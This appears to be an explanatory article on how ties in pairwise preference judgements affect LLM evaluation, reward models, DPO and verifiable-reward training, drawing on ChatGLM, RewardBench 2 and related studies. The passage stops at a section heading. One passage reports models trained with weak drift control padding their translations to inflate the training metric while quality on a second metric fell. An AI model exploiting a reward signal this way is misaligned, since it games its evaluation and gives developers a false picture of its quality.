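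Automated judging is becoming cheaper. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight models matched the strongest commercial ones on pass-or-fail grading at 1–10% of the price. Requiring every judge on a panel to accept a proof let through fewer bad proofs than a majority vote did, but rejected more good ones. In a comparison between two models, the stricter rule would probably turn some wins into ties, both deserved and undeserved.

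An AI judge that is shown what programs do can't always predict which one people will prefer. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge the output and screenshots from pairs of AI-written programs that people had voted on. The judge matched the human verdict 60.4% of the time. Having it compare the programs on one criterion at a time and giving it guidance about what people tend to value raised this to 66.3%.

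Their check for order effects could also help with human raters. For each criterion, the judge compared the two programs again in the opposite order, and the team discarded any verdict that changed. A rater who picks the same position both times is probably guessing. Repeating a sample of comparisons in reverse order would show how many decisive verdicts are really ties.

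## How much depends on the rule for calling a tie?

The tie rate also depends on how large a difference raters must see before they pick a winner. The data behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of whether people want a chatbot to use personal information about them, suggest how large this effect can be. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on the person's stored memories. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two "about the same".

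Of the 821 judgements that passed the quality checks, 148 were "about the same", a tie rate of 18%. For their own model, the researchers kept only the 291 "much better" verdicts. Counting slight preferences as ties would raise the tie rate to 65%, even though an AI model had selected the pairs because the two answers differed substantially. The 65% is only a rough guide, because people might have used the scale differently if they had known that a slight preference counted as a tie.

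Some of the ties under ChatGLM's lenient rule were probably slight preferences too.

### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley–Terry formula can describe a lenient rule once it includes a threshold, which the statisticians Rao and Kupper added in 1967. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains their reasoning that some judges have no real preference because they can't perceive a small difference. In Rao and Kupper's model, the rater perceives the gap between the scores rA and rB with some random error. The rater picks A if the perceived gap is larger than a margin m in A's favour, picks B if it is larger than m in B's favour, and otherwise calls a tie. A lenient rule makes m larger.

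If a = exp(rA), b = exp(rB) and ν = exp(m), the probabilities are

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + νa)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The margin m is the natural logarithm of ν, so with no margin ν is 1 and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. If the two answers are equally good, the probability of a tie is (ν − 1) / (ν + 1). A 70% tie rate then requires ν to be about 5.67, which makes m about 1.73. In the basic Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 1.73 gives the better answer an 85% chance of winning, so a rater with this margin ignores sizeable differences.

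Roger Davidson published a different model in 1970. In the notation of Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = a : b : δ√(ab)

so that

P(tie) = δ√(ab) / (a + b + δ√(ab))

The parameter δ sets how common ties are. When two answers are equally good, the tie rate is δ / (2 + δ), so a 70% tie rate requires a δ of about 4.67. Chen and colleagues write δ as 2ν, which makes ν about 2.33 at the same tie rate.

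The two models differ in their assumption about the comparisons that still produce a winner. Davidson started from a principle of the psychologist Duncan Luce, which implies that the ratio of A's wins to B's wins depends only on the strengths of A and B. A rule that calls ties more readily therefore removes the same proportion of wins from each. Under Rao and Kupper's threshold, such a rule makes the decisive comparisons more one-sided, because the weaker answer seldom seems better by a wide margin.

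If raters with no tie option would pick A 60% of the time, Davidson's model with δ at 4.67 predicts that A wins 18% of comparisons and B wins 12%, so A still wins 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties. The Rao–Kupper model with ν at 5.67 predicts 20.9% and 10.5%, so A wins two-thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties. The ChatGLM team wanted a win to mean a clear advantage, which is closer to Rao and Kupper's assumption.

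*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fits versions of both models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties. If all the arena's models were equally strong, that tie rate would imply a ν of about 1.5 and a δ of about 0.5. Many were not, so the true values are somewhat higher, but they are still far below ChatGLM's. This means that ChatGLM's raters applied a much wider margin, saw much more similar answers, or both.

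Both formulas also predict that ties become rarer as the gap between two models grows, but the arena evidence for this is mixed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that ties are concentrated among pairs of models with small margins. Tang and colleagues, however, found that the arena's tie rate hardly fell until the gap between two models' ratings was very large. A voter sees only two answers to one question, and the models' overall ratings may be a poor guide to how different those answers are.

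### Can a lenient rule explain ChatGLM's ties?

A lenient rule for calling a tie could easily account for the overall tie rate of 55%. But the same rule applied to all eight categories, so it can't by itself explain why raters called a tie on 69% of the mathematics, programming and logic prompts and only 48% of the others.

The RLHF model had larger leads in some of the other categories, and larger leads should push more comparisons past the threshold. This effect can be set aside in mathematics, logic, multilingual and semantic extraction, where the two models were close to level and the RLHF model won between 53% and 60% of the decisive comparisons. With a single threshold, both formulas predict nearly the same tie rate in all four categories. Raters called ties on 67 of the 100 mathematics and logic prompts, but on 47 of the 100 multilingual and semantic extraction prompts. Chance would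 produce a gap this wide with a probability of about 0.004. That figure understates the role of chance because the categories were picked after seeing the results, but the RLHF model's average lead is clearly not the whole explanation.

The remaining possibility is that raters more often saw only slight differences between answers in mathematics and programming. If differences in quality follow a bell curve centred on zero and raters ignore any difference within a fixed margin, the typical difference in mathematics, programming and logic would have to be only about 37% smaller than in the other categories to produce tie rates of 69% and 48% respectively.

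Two correct solutions to an equation, or two guides to installing the same software, could easily differ much less than two stories do, and a lenient rule for calling a tie would then turn most such comparisons into ties.

Jung and colleagues checked mathematics votes on Chatbot Arena and found that in about 38% of all the pairs, voters picked a winner between two correct answers. If voters had been told to ignore small differences in style, most of those votes could have become ties. That could raise the arena's estimated tie rate for mathematics from 29–46% to ChatGLM's 70%, even if raters caught every wrong answer.

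A wrong answer is much worse than a correct one, but a rater who suspects an error in the fifth line of a solution and can't confirm it has only a slight preference. The rater would probably call a tie under a lenient rule, but act on the suspicion if forced to choose. The tie rule and the difficulty of checking answers can therefore both contribute to the same tie, and the published ChatGLM percentages don't show how much each contributes.

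### How the scoring of ties changes the result

Developers also have to decide what a tie is worth, and the choice can change their conclusions. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, makes this easy to see. If a model's score against another is p, its lead in Elo points is

400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In mathematics the half-win convention gives the RLHF model a score of 16% + 35% = 51%, or a lead of 7 points. Dropping the ties leaves 8 wins out of 15, or a lead of 23 points.

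The table shows the RLHF model's lead in five categories. The Rao–Kupper column gives the lead estimated from the shares of wins, ties and losses, with a separate threshold for each category.

| Category | Tie rate | Half-win convention | Rao–Kupper model | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 52% | 115 | 177 | 280 |
| Role-play | 42% | 92 | 116 | 168 |
| Knowledge | 50% | 78 | 108 | 164 |
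| Programming | 72% | 56 | 129 | 226 |
| Mathematics | 70% | 7 | 14 | 23 |

Mathematics shows almost no gain by any method, but programming's lead quadruples when ties are dropped, moving it from fourth to second of the eight categories, ahead of role-play and knowledge. A developer deciding where RLHF had worked could draw opposite conclusions about programming and role-play from the same verdicts, depending on the method. The 226-point lead is very uncertain because it rests on 14 decisive comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from about −6 to 520.

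When there are only two models to compare, Davidson's model gives exactly the same leads as dropping the ties, because in that model leniency doesn't affect the ratio of wins. The Rao–Kupper estimates fall between those from dropping the ties and those from the half-win convention. For programming, they imply that raters who had to choose would have picked the RLHF model 68% of the time, compared with a win rate of 79% when ties are dropped and a score of 58% under the half-win convention. If the lenient rule worked as a margin, as Hou and colleagues intended, then dropping the ties exaggerates the RLHF model's lead and the half-win convention understates it.

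When many models are ranked, the method affects their order less than it affects the size of the gaps between them. Firth and colleagues point out that if every pair of competitors meets equally often, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. This holds however common ties are.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when 15 experts compared Chinese paintings. Davidson's model and Elo, which counts a tie as half a win, ranked the paintings in almost the same order. The two methods' scores were also close when both were anchored to a few reference paintings, but diverged without them. The ChatGLM categories have no such common reference, so comparing leads between a category with 42% ties and one with 72% is risky.

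### Which options should raters have?

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes three ways for AI judges to compare two answers. In the first, the judge must pick one. The second adds a tie option, and the third replaces it with separate options for "both good" and "both bad". Human evaluations use the same designs, along with graded scales of preference.

A judging method that produces few distinct verdicts can hide real differences between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on the same 7,000 pairs in two ways. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different scores, and in 3,662 pairs it gave both answers the same score although the reference judgement favoured one of them. When it compared the two answers directly, with ties still allowed, it picked a winner in 97.9% of those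 pairs and reached 78.5% accuracy. Most of the ties therefore came from the scoring method. However, GPT-5 used the tie option in only 3.9% of direct comparisons, and people use it far more often.

Asking for a preference has a smaller effect on human raters. For *SAM Audio* (2025), which presents a model for isolating sounds in recordings, people scored two outputs side by side. Raters agreed more when they also had to state a preference as a tie-breaker. This widened the average gap between scores by about 0.15 points, which helped most when the outputs were nearly tied. Some raters may have adjusted their scores to match their stated preference, so the wider gap doesn't prove that they heard a larger difference. Scoring both outputs took about two minutes per pair, compared with one minute for a preference alone.

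Forcing a choice has drawbacks too. In experiments for *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021), people comparing images could press "not sure". The paper cites earlier image tests in which this option reduced stress and fatigue, and an audiology study that concluded that forcing a choice may make comparisons less efficient.

A more serious objection in mathematics is that a forced verdict can reflect only style or chance when both answers are correct. The GPT-5 result of 78.5% doesn't resolve this objection, because it covers only pairs in which the reference judgement favoured one answer. Both answers were correct in two-thirds of the arena's checked mathematics pairs.

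Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons suit mathematics better than a single tie button because they would show whether ties came from problems that were too easy or too hard. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, gave four raters a similar choice when they compared tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes. The raters agreed to call two replies equally poor if both lacked factual accuracy. A rater who can't tell which answer is right needs a third option, such as "I am not sure".

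Two answers can tie because their different strengths cancel out. In one of Petukhova and Kochmar's examples, one tutor gave the pupil a clearer next step and the other was more encouraging. An earlier scoring scheme that weighted every criterion equally gave both replies the same total. Neither model of ties can represent this situation, because each reduces an answer to one number.

Asking raters to mark errors as well as choose also changes their verdicts. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing different designs on the same answers. The same three professional translators judged each translation under all three designs. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two side by side, or chose between two on a five-point scale without marking errors.

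When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked it consistently in both only 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, but 68% of the time if they saw them together. Inconsistent marking makes one of two equally flawed answers look better, so it can turn a deserved tie into a win. The five-point choice cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it was less sensitive to subtle differences. Agreement between raters was only fair under every design, ranging from 0.22 to 0.36 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

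The equivalent in mathematics would be to have raters mark the first wrong line of each solution before giving a verdict. Seeing the two solutions together would also make them more likely to notice a shared mistake. None of these experiments varied the tie option for people judging mathematics solutions, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

With a five-point or seven-point scale, evaluators can set the threshold for a tie after they have the verdicts. They can count slight preferences as wins or as ties, or report both results. Meta used a seven-point scale for Llama 3 but published only the win rates based on clear preferences, so readers cannot compare the two rules. ChatGLM's raters had only one tie option, so nobody can recover their slight preferences from the data.

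*ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, shows one way to base the threshold on evidence. The paper compared an AI judge's scores with 2,990 decisive human preferences. When the judge's scores for two figures differed by less than two points, the judge agreed with the human choice about half the time, no better than guessing. When they differed by more than ten points, it agreed 87% of the time. The paper therefore treated gaps of less than two points as ties. A developer with mathematics problems whose answers are known could do the same for human raters, by finding how strong a preference must be before it usually favours the correct answer.

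### How reliable are slight preferences?

Discarding slight preferences loses useful information unless they are mostly noise. Ten participants in the memory study returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had originally called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use for testing their model.

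The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two groups about one time in six. The 95% interval for the slight preferences runs from about 41% to 74%, so they could be little more consistent than chance or as consistent as the strong ones.

Slight preferences are still informative even if the 58.6% is taken at face value. If each person has a real preference and every change of verdict was a reversal, the calculation used for the olympiad judges' error rate implies that people reported their preference correctly about 71% of the time when it was slight and 85% when it was strong. A rule that turns slight preferences into ties would therefore discard verdicts that usually matched what the person preferred. That matters in an evaluation like ChatGLM's, which had only 15 decisive comparisons in mathematics.

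Petukhova and Kochmar's raters also agreed less on close calls. They agreed perfectly on 22 pairs that an earlier scoring had separated clearly. On the 64 pairs with small or no differences in score, their kappa was 0.62, which is still substantial agreement. The replies were about mathematics, but the raters judged how well each one would teach a pupil, not just whether it was correct.

Zhao and colleagues found that the experts who called the most ties agreed least with the group's consensus. Tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% between experts. The team concluded that too many ties obscure real differences in quality, but the pattern comes from only 15 people, and it would also appear if some raters found the paintings harder to judge. The experts were fairly consistent, giving the same verdict on 78–93% of the pairs they saw twice.

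The memory and painting studies measure taste, so their results apply only partly to mathematics. People can change their minds about which answer they like, but a rater who has found a division by zero will probably still reject the solution three days later. Frequent ties make a rater of paintings look unreliable, because the experts' consensus is the only standard available, but in mathematics they can be a sign of accuracy. The former olympiad competitors in the earlier worked example would call about 58 ties in 100 comparisons, nearly all of them correct.

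The variation between raters is more likely to carry over. Zhao's experts had the same three options and similar written criteria, yet some never called a tie and others did so a quarter of the time. Hou and colleagues do not report whether the same people judged all eight categories. If specialists judged the mathematics and programming prompts and other raters judged the writing, their different habits could explain some of the gap between 69% and 48%, even though everyone had the same written rule.

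## What happens to tied comparisons when a reward model is trained?

The 70% and 72% tie rates come from an evaluation of finished ChatGLM models, so those ties had no effect on training. The reward model's training data came from a separate collection of 221,866 comparisons. Hou and colleagues removed the ties from that collection but do not report the tie rate. Many developers also remove ties, because the usual training formula needs a winner and a loser. But removing them can change the mix of subjects in the training data and the kinds of differences between answers that decide the remaining comparisons.

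### From comparisons to a reward in ChatGLM

The ChatGLM team sorted its prompts by user intention and made sure each category had enough. It also used a classifier to help screen out unclear or unanswerable prompts, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number. The paper's introduction says the SFT model wrote both answers in each pair, but its data section says various chat models wrote them, with varied sampling settings. If the answers came from several models, they probably differed more than the SFT and RLHF answers did in the evaluation, so raters would have tied less often.

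After the raters had judged the pairs, the team removed ties and cyclic preferences. A cycle occurs when raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. A tie has no place in the training loss at all:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry penalty written in terms of the gap between the two scores. The team also added the squares of both scores to the loss, which discourages scores far from zero and made training steadier.

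Raters tend to like longer answers, so the team balanced the data by length. It grouped pairs by the difference in length between their two answers, then evened out each group so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. For example, in a group of pairs that differ by 100 to 150 tokens, the longer answer might win 700 times and lose 300 times before balancing. Afterwards the two counts are equal, so a reward model can't lower its loss in that group just by scoring longer answers higher. Narrower groups remove more of the bias.

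Before the reinforcement learning, the team used the finished reward model to drop prompts on which the SFT model's answers all scored about the same. During PPO, the reward for a new answer was its score minus the score of a reference answer written in advance, less the drift penalty. The team subtracted the reference score because scores for different tasks sat at very different levels, so a high score could reflect the type of prompt and not the quality of the answer. The subtraction makes scores comparable across prompts, but it can't separate tied answers to the same prompt. If a correct solution and an incorrect one both score 1.0, they still have the same reward after the subtraction.

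For the DPO version of ChatGLM, the team used the reward model to build pairs whose answers had different scores, so pairs that the reward model rated as equal were unlikely to reach the training data.

### How the filters could thin out mathematics

Any effect of these filters on mathematics and programming has to be inferred, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be. If each of the eight evaluation categories had supplied the same number of training comparisons, and raters had judged answers tied as often as they did in the evaluation, removing ties would have cut the combined share of mathematics and programming from 25% to 16%. The real effect was probably smaller if the training answers were more varied or the tie rule was stricter.

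The prompt filter could then remove more prompts. Suppose the SFT model writes four solutions to an equation, two correct and two incorrect, and the reward model scores them 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The filter would drop the prompt because the scores hardly vary, although the SFT model could have learned a good deal from it. It would keep a role-play prompt whose four replies scored −1, 0, 1 and 2. The filter should drop an easy sum that the SFT model always solves, but it can't distinguish that case from one in which the reward model misses the errors.

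The comparisons left after ties are discarded may carry little information about correctness. In the arena votes on mathematics that Jung and colleagues checked, voters picked a winner between two correct answers in about 38 of every 100 pairs. They picked a correct answer over an incorrect one in at most 17. A reward model trained on those votes would therefore learn from at least two choices based on style, or some other difference, for each choice of a correct answer over an incorrect one. ChatGLM's hired raters may have done better than arena voters, particularly if their tie rule discouraged them from choosing on style.

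### What the reward model learned

The team tested the reward model on comparisons with carefully checked verdicts, using tasks from the human evaluation. The 32-billion-parameter version gave the higher score to the raters' preferred answer 65% of the time and the 6-billion-parameter version 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Meta's 70-billion-parameter reward model for Llama 2 reached about 64%, though on a different test set. On its own training data, the larger ChatGLM reward model matched only 68% of the verdicts, which inconsistent raters could partly explain.

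Agreement with raters is also not the same as agreement with the right answer. Suppose that raters choose the correct answer in 74% of split pairs, as arena voters did, that the reward model agrees with raters 65% of the time, and that its disagreements are unrelated to whether the raters were right. It then prefers the correct answer in

0.65 × 0.74 + 0.35 × 0.26 = 57%

of split pairs. The paper gives no accuracy for separate subjects, so this figure is only an illustration. It fits the weakness in reasoning and code that the team reported.

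Answers grew longer despite length balancing. The RLHF model's answers were 24% longer on average than the SFT model's (the paper reports 22.9%, which doesn't match its own averages), and the DPO version's were longer still, at 410.9 tokens. One explanation is that balancing removes length as a direct clue, but not the features that often come with it, such as headings, lists and extra examples. Some of the additional text may also have been useful. However, PPO shortened the 6-billion-parameter model's answers from 255.3 tokens to 237.4, while DPO lengthened them to 427.5.

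### What ties do to the reward's scale

When a rater sees no difference between two answers, a developer can make the rater choose, discard the comparison, or train with a formula that includes ties. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assumed that raters follow the Rao–Kupper formula, which has a margin for ties, and pick at random when they see no difference but aren't allowed to call a tie. Under these assumptions, a reward model that uses the basic Bradley–Terry formula learns gaps between the answers' scores that are too small.

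Suppose the true gap between two answers is 1, and the margin is set so that equally good answers tie 70% of the time. The better answer then wins 32% of comparisons, loses 6% and ties in the rest. If raters must choose and the ties split evenly, it wins 63%, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a gap of 0.54, which is too small. The ChatGLM team removed its ties instead. Under the same assumptions, the better answer wins 84% of the remaining comparisons, and the learned gap is 1.67, which is too large.

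| Treatment of ties | Gap the reward model learns (true gap 1) |
|---|---|
| Include them with the Rao–Kupper formula | 1.00 |
| Force raters to choose | 0.54 |
| Remove them | 1.67 |

The size of the gap matters because PPO trains the model to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. An exaggerated gap makes it worth drifting further for the same real improvement. If raters follow Davidson's formula instead, removing ties leaves the gap unchanged.

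Liu and colleagues also devised a correction for data collected without a tie option, which estimates the true gap from the shrunken one during training. They tested it on a public set of human preferences from Anthropic. For a very small model, accuracy on unseen comparisons rose from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% with the correction. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction won 55.8% of its comparisons with an ordinary DPO model when Llama 3 was the judge, and 53.7% when Qwen2 was. These win rates leave out ties, so the corrected model's lead was smaller as a share of all comparisons.

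In another experiment, the team trained on ties. No large set of human verdicts with ties was available, so they used Llama 3 and Qwen2 to label the Anthropic pairs. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 labelled 3,553 (about 2%). People declare ties far more often, so the AI labels are a poor substitute for human ones. The tie-aware model's lead over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data and was clearest when every pair was a tie. However, ordinary DPO trained on the same pairs and had to treat one answer in each tie as the winner. The experiment therefore shows that labelling a tie as a win is harmful, but not that including ties is better than removing them.

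### Ties in direct preference optimization

In DPO, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Let π be the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π0 the probability that the starting model gave it. The gap for a pair is

d = β × [log(π(winner) / π0(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π0(loser))]

and the loss is −log σ(d). The gap d plays the same part as the difference between two reward scores, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

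Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula inside DPO with the two formulas that allow ties. In the Rao–Kupper version, with m as the margin and ν = exp(m), the losses are

win: −log σ(d − m)

tie: −log[(ν² − 1) × σ(d − m) × σ(−d − m)]

A win still pushes d up, while a tie pulls it towards zero from either side. The table shows the strength and direction of the push for one tied pair, using the team's setting, in which equally good answers tie half the time. Ordinary DPO has to count one of the two tied answers as the winner.

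| Current gap d | Ordinary DPO | Tie, Rao–Kupper | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.88 | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | +0.12 | −0.67 | −0.23 |

When two answers are tied, ordinary DPO keeps widening the reward gap in favour of the nominal winner, even when the gap is already 2. The tie-aware versions shrink any nonzero gap.

A gap of zero means that the relative odds of the two answers should stay as they were in the starting model, not that the answers should be equally likely. If the SFT model was five times as likely to write the first solution as the second, the trained model should be too. PPO is meant to produce the same result when the reward model gives both answers the same score, so in both methods ties mainly discourage changes in these odds.

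In the translation tests, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half the training pairs were ties. The starting model scored 61.6. Ordinary DPO reached 67.1 when trained on clear pairs alone, apart from one run that went wrong, and at most 66.6 with ties added. Both tie-aware versions of DPO reached 67.1 with ties included, and they drifted less than half as far from the starting model as ordinary DPO did at the same score.

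The other test trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise posts. An automatic judge compared its summaries with 256 written by people. With β fixed at 0.3, the win rate was 58.6% for ordinary DPO trained on ties, 63.7% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs only, and 68.0% and 68.8% for the tie-aware versions. Across several values of β, however, ordinary DPO on clear pairs and the Davidson version both peaked at 71.5%. Each rate is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so these figures don't show that ties improve the best achievable result, though they are better evidence that a tie-aware formula makes ties safe to include.

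Without ties in the data, DPO produced models that were far too confident about equal answers. On unseen pairs of near-equal translations, the score gaps from a model trained only on clear pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, and a gap that large implies near certainty about which translation is better. Tie-aware training reduced the standard deviation to between 1.3 and 2.0. With the Rao–Kupper formula, the share of unseen ties identified correctly rose from 33% to 72%, but accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. A reward model like ChatGLM's, which also trained without ties, might similarly assign large gaps to equally good solutions, although its penalty on extreme scores should limit this.

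Ties gave some protection against padding. The run with clear pairs and the weakest drift control produced Chinese-to-English translations three times as long as the references. It scored highest on the metric used in training (67.7), but its score on a second metric fell from 77.9 to 70.2, below the untrained model's. With ties and the same drift control, translations were only 16–22% longer than the references. In French-to-English tests with much less data, though, some tie-aware models also wrote translations at least 50% longer than the references.

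Chen and colleagues built their ties from automatic scores, and they note that written guidelines for raters often rule out ties. So neither their study nor Liu's tests mathematics ties given by people who may have been unable to check the answers.

### Which ties are informative?

If both solutions are correct, a tie is accurate training data. It trains the reward model not to change the score for a different method or a neater layout, which works against the bias towards style and length. A tie between two wrong solutions is accurate too if they are equally bad, but the model can't learn from it what a correct solution looks like. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the two scores. Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons would help a method that also learns from single answers, but not one that learns only from score gaps.

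A tie is misleading if only one solution is correct and the rater couldn't tell which. The hypothetical raters who resolved half of the split pairs and called the rest ties produced 80 ties in 100 comparisons, and 20 of those ties (25%) were misleading. For the former olympiad competitors, with their 5% error rate, about 4 of 58 ties (7%) were misleading. Training on ties is therefore much safer when the raters are experts.

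A misleading tie does less damage than a vote for the wrong answer, but it still weakens the signal from raters who chose the right one. Suppose that half of the raters pick the correct solution in a split pair and the other half call a tie. If the ties are removed, every remaining verdict favours the correct solution, and only the drift penalty limits the reward gap. If the ties are included at Chen and colleagues' Rao–Kupper setting, the best-fitting gap is 1.27, equivalent to a 78% preference for the correct solution under Bradley–Terry. Removing the ties would be the better choice here, but when both solutions are correct it discards useful information. An "I am not sure" button would help developers tell the two cases apart.

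Slight preferences raise a similar problem. For its DPO training, Meta kept only the pairs in which Llama 3's raters called one answer better or much better, and discarded those with similar answers. The 2026 memory study kept only its "much better" verdicts. DPO with an offset wastes less data, because it uses the strength of a preference to set how large the gap between the two answers' scores must be. The Rao–Kupper loss for a win is a simple case of this method, in which the required gap is the same for every pair.

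Another approach is to look for uncertainty in data that records only winners. Liu and colleagues point to an earlier project that trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic preferences, then measured the average gap between the two answers' scores and how much the ten models disagreed about it. In one comparison, a user wanted help planning an outdoor running routine, and both answers were short questions about what kind of running or programme the user had in mind. The average gap was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the recorded winner is close to a coin toss. This test can find ties that raters had to break, but in mathematics it could also mark a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer as a tie if all ten models missed the same error.

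### Do reward models recognise equally good answers?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. One area, Ties, has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A model's score in this area depends on whether it rates every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

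Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "black" 1.1. It passes both checks, because the correct answers, "red" and "green", score highest, and the 0.5 gap between "green" and "black" is larger than the 0.4 gap between "red" and "green". If "red" scored 3.0, the model would fail the second check. Training against that reward would push a language model towards "red" more strongly than away from "black".

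The mathematics area has 183 prompts, from school geometry to university calculus. Each has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. Every example was checked by hand. The table shows some of the published results for reward models and general AI models acting as judges.

| Model | Type | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 89.8 | 81.1 |
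| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AI judge | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 74.9 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | Reward model | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1 70B) | Reward model | 69.9 | 86.2 |

The dedicated reward models in the table chose a wrong solution on 22–30% of the mathematics prompts. These scores are from 2025 and don't cover newer models, and each mathematics score is based on 183 prompts, which makes it uncertain by about 6 points. A good score on ties didn't guarantee a good score on mathematics, or vice versa. INF-ORM was the best of the six on ties and the worst on mathematics, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly better than Claude Opus 4 on mathematics but 16 points worse on ties.

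Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and found that mathematics scores depended more on the starting model than on the preference data. Their best reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which was already strong at mathematics, scored 71.6 on mathematics, slightly above the 69.9 of one built on a Llama model ten times its size. Adding a second set of preference data left its mathematics score unchanged but raised its score on ties from 56.0 to 87.6. The ChatGLM reward model began as a copy of the SFT model, so its ability to judge a solution may have come more from the SFT model than from the 221,866 comparisons.

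A better score on ties may not lead to a better language model. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the reward models' mathematics scores strongly predicted results on mathematics and coding tests, more so than their scores on ties. The team then ran PPO with 17 reward models. Those that came from the same model family as the language model and had trained on similar prompts all gave nearly the same result, though their overall benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. PPO with them raised the language model's average on nine tests from 54 to about 60. One reward model from a different family scored 72.9 on the benchmark, but PPO with it raised the average only to 54.5.

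## What can reward reasoning where human preference gives little signal?

Many mathematics problems have a known answer, and programs can be tested. Developers can therefore reward correct solutions directly, without asking raters to choose between two of them. This approach has produced large gains on competition problems, but it depends on the quality of the check. Written proofs, explanations and interface designs have no ready-made check, and the substitutes developers have built still rely on human judgement at some stage.

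### How a verifiable reward works

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describes it as an improvement over RLHF because it needs no human feedback. People still have to write the problems and supply the answers or tests.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, used a typical version to train models that solve competition problems by mixing written reasoning with short programs. Training on one problem works like this:

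1. The model writes eight solutions, which differ by chance.
2. A program reads the final answer in each solution and compares it with the known answer, treating equivalent forms as equal.
3. A solution earns 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. A correct solution that ran code also earns a bonus.
4. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each reward with the average of the eight. It makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

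The strength of the push depends on a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average reward without the bonus is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one solution is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Luo and colleagues replace such problems in the batch with others.

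In programming, tests take the place of the known answer. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave a program a reward of 10 if it passed every test for its problem and 0 otherwise.

A group of solutions that are all correct or all incorrect is like a tie, because it gives the model no reason to favour one solution over another. Unlike some ties, it never results from a rater failing to see a difference. It is also rarer than a tie between two answers, as the table shows. Each figure is the chance that a set of solutions contains at least one success and one failure, assuming every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

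| Chance of solving the problem | Two solutions | Eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 57% |
| 98% | 4% | 15% |

Checking a group of solutions that includes both correct and wrong ones also gives more information than one human comparison. If two of eight solutions are correct, the eight checks rank 12 pairs, because each correct solution is better than each of the six wrong ones. A rater who compares two answers ranks one pair at most, and none if the verdict is a tie.

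### Results in programming

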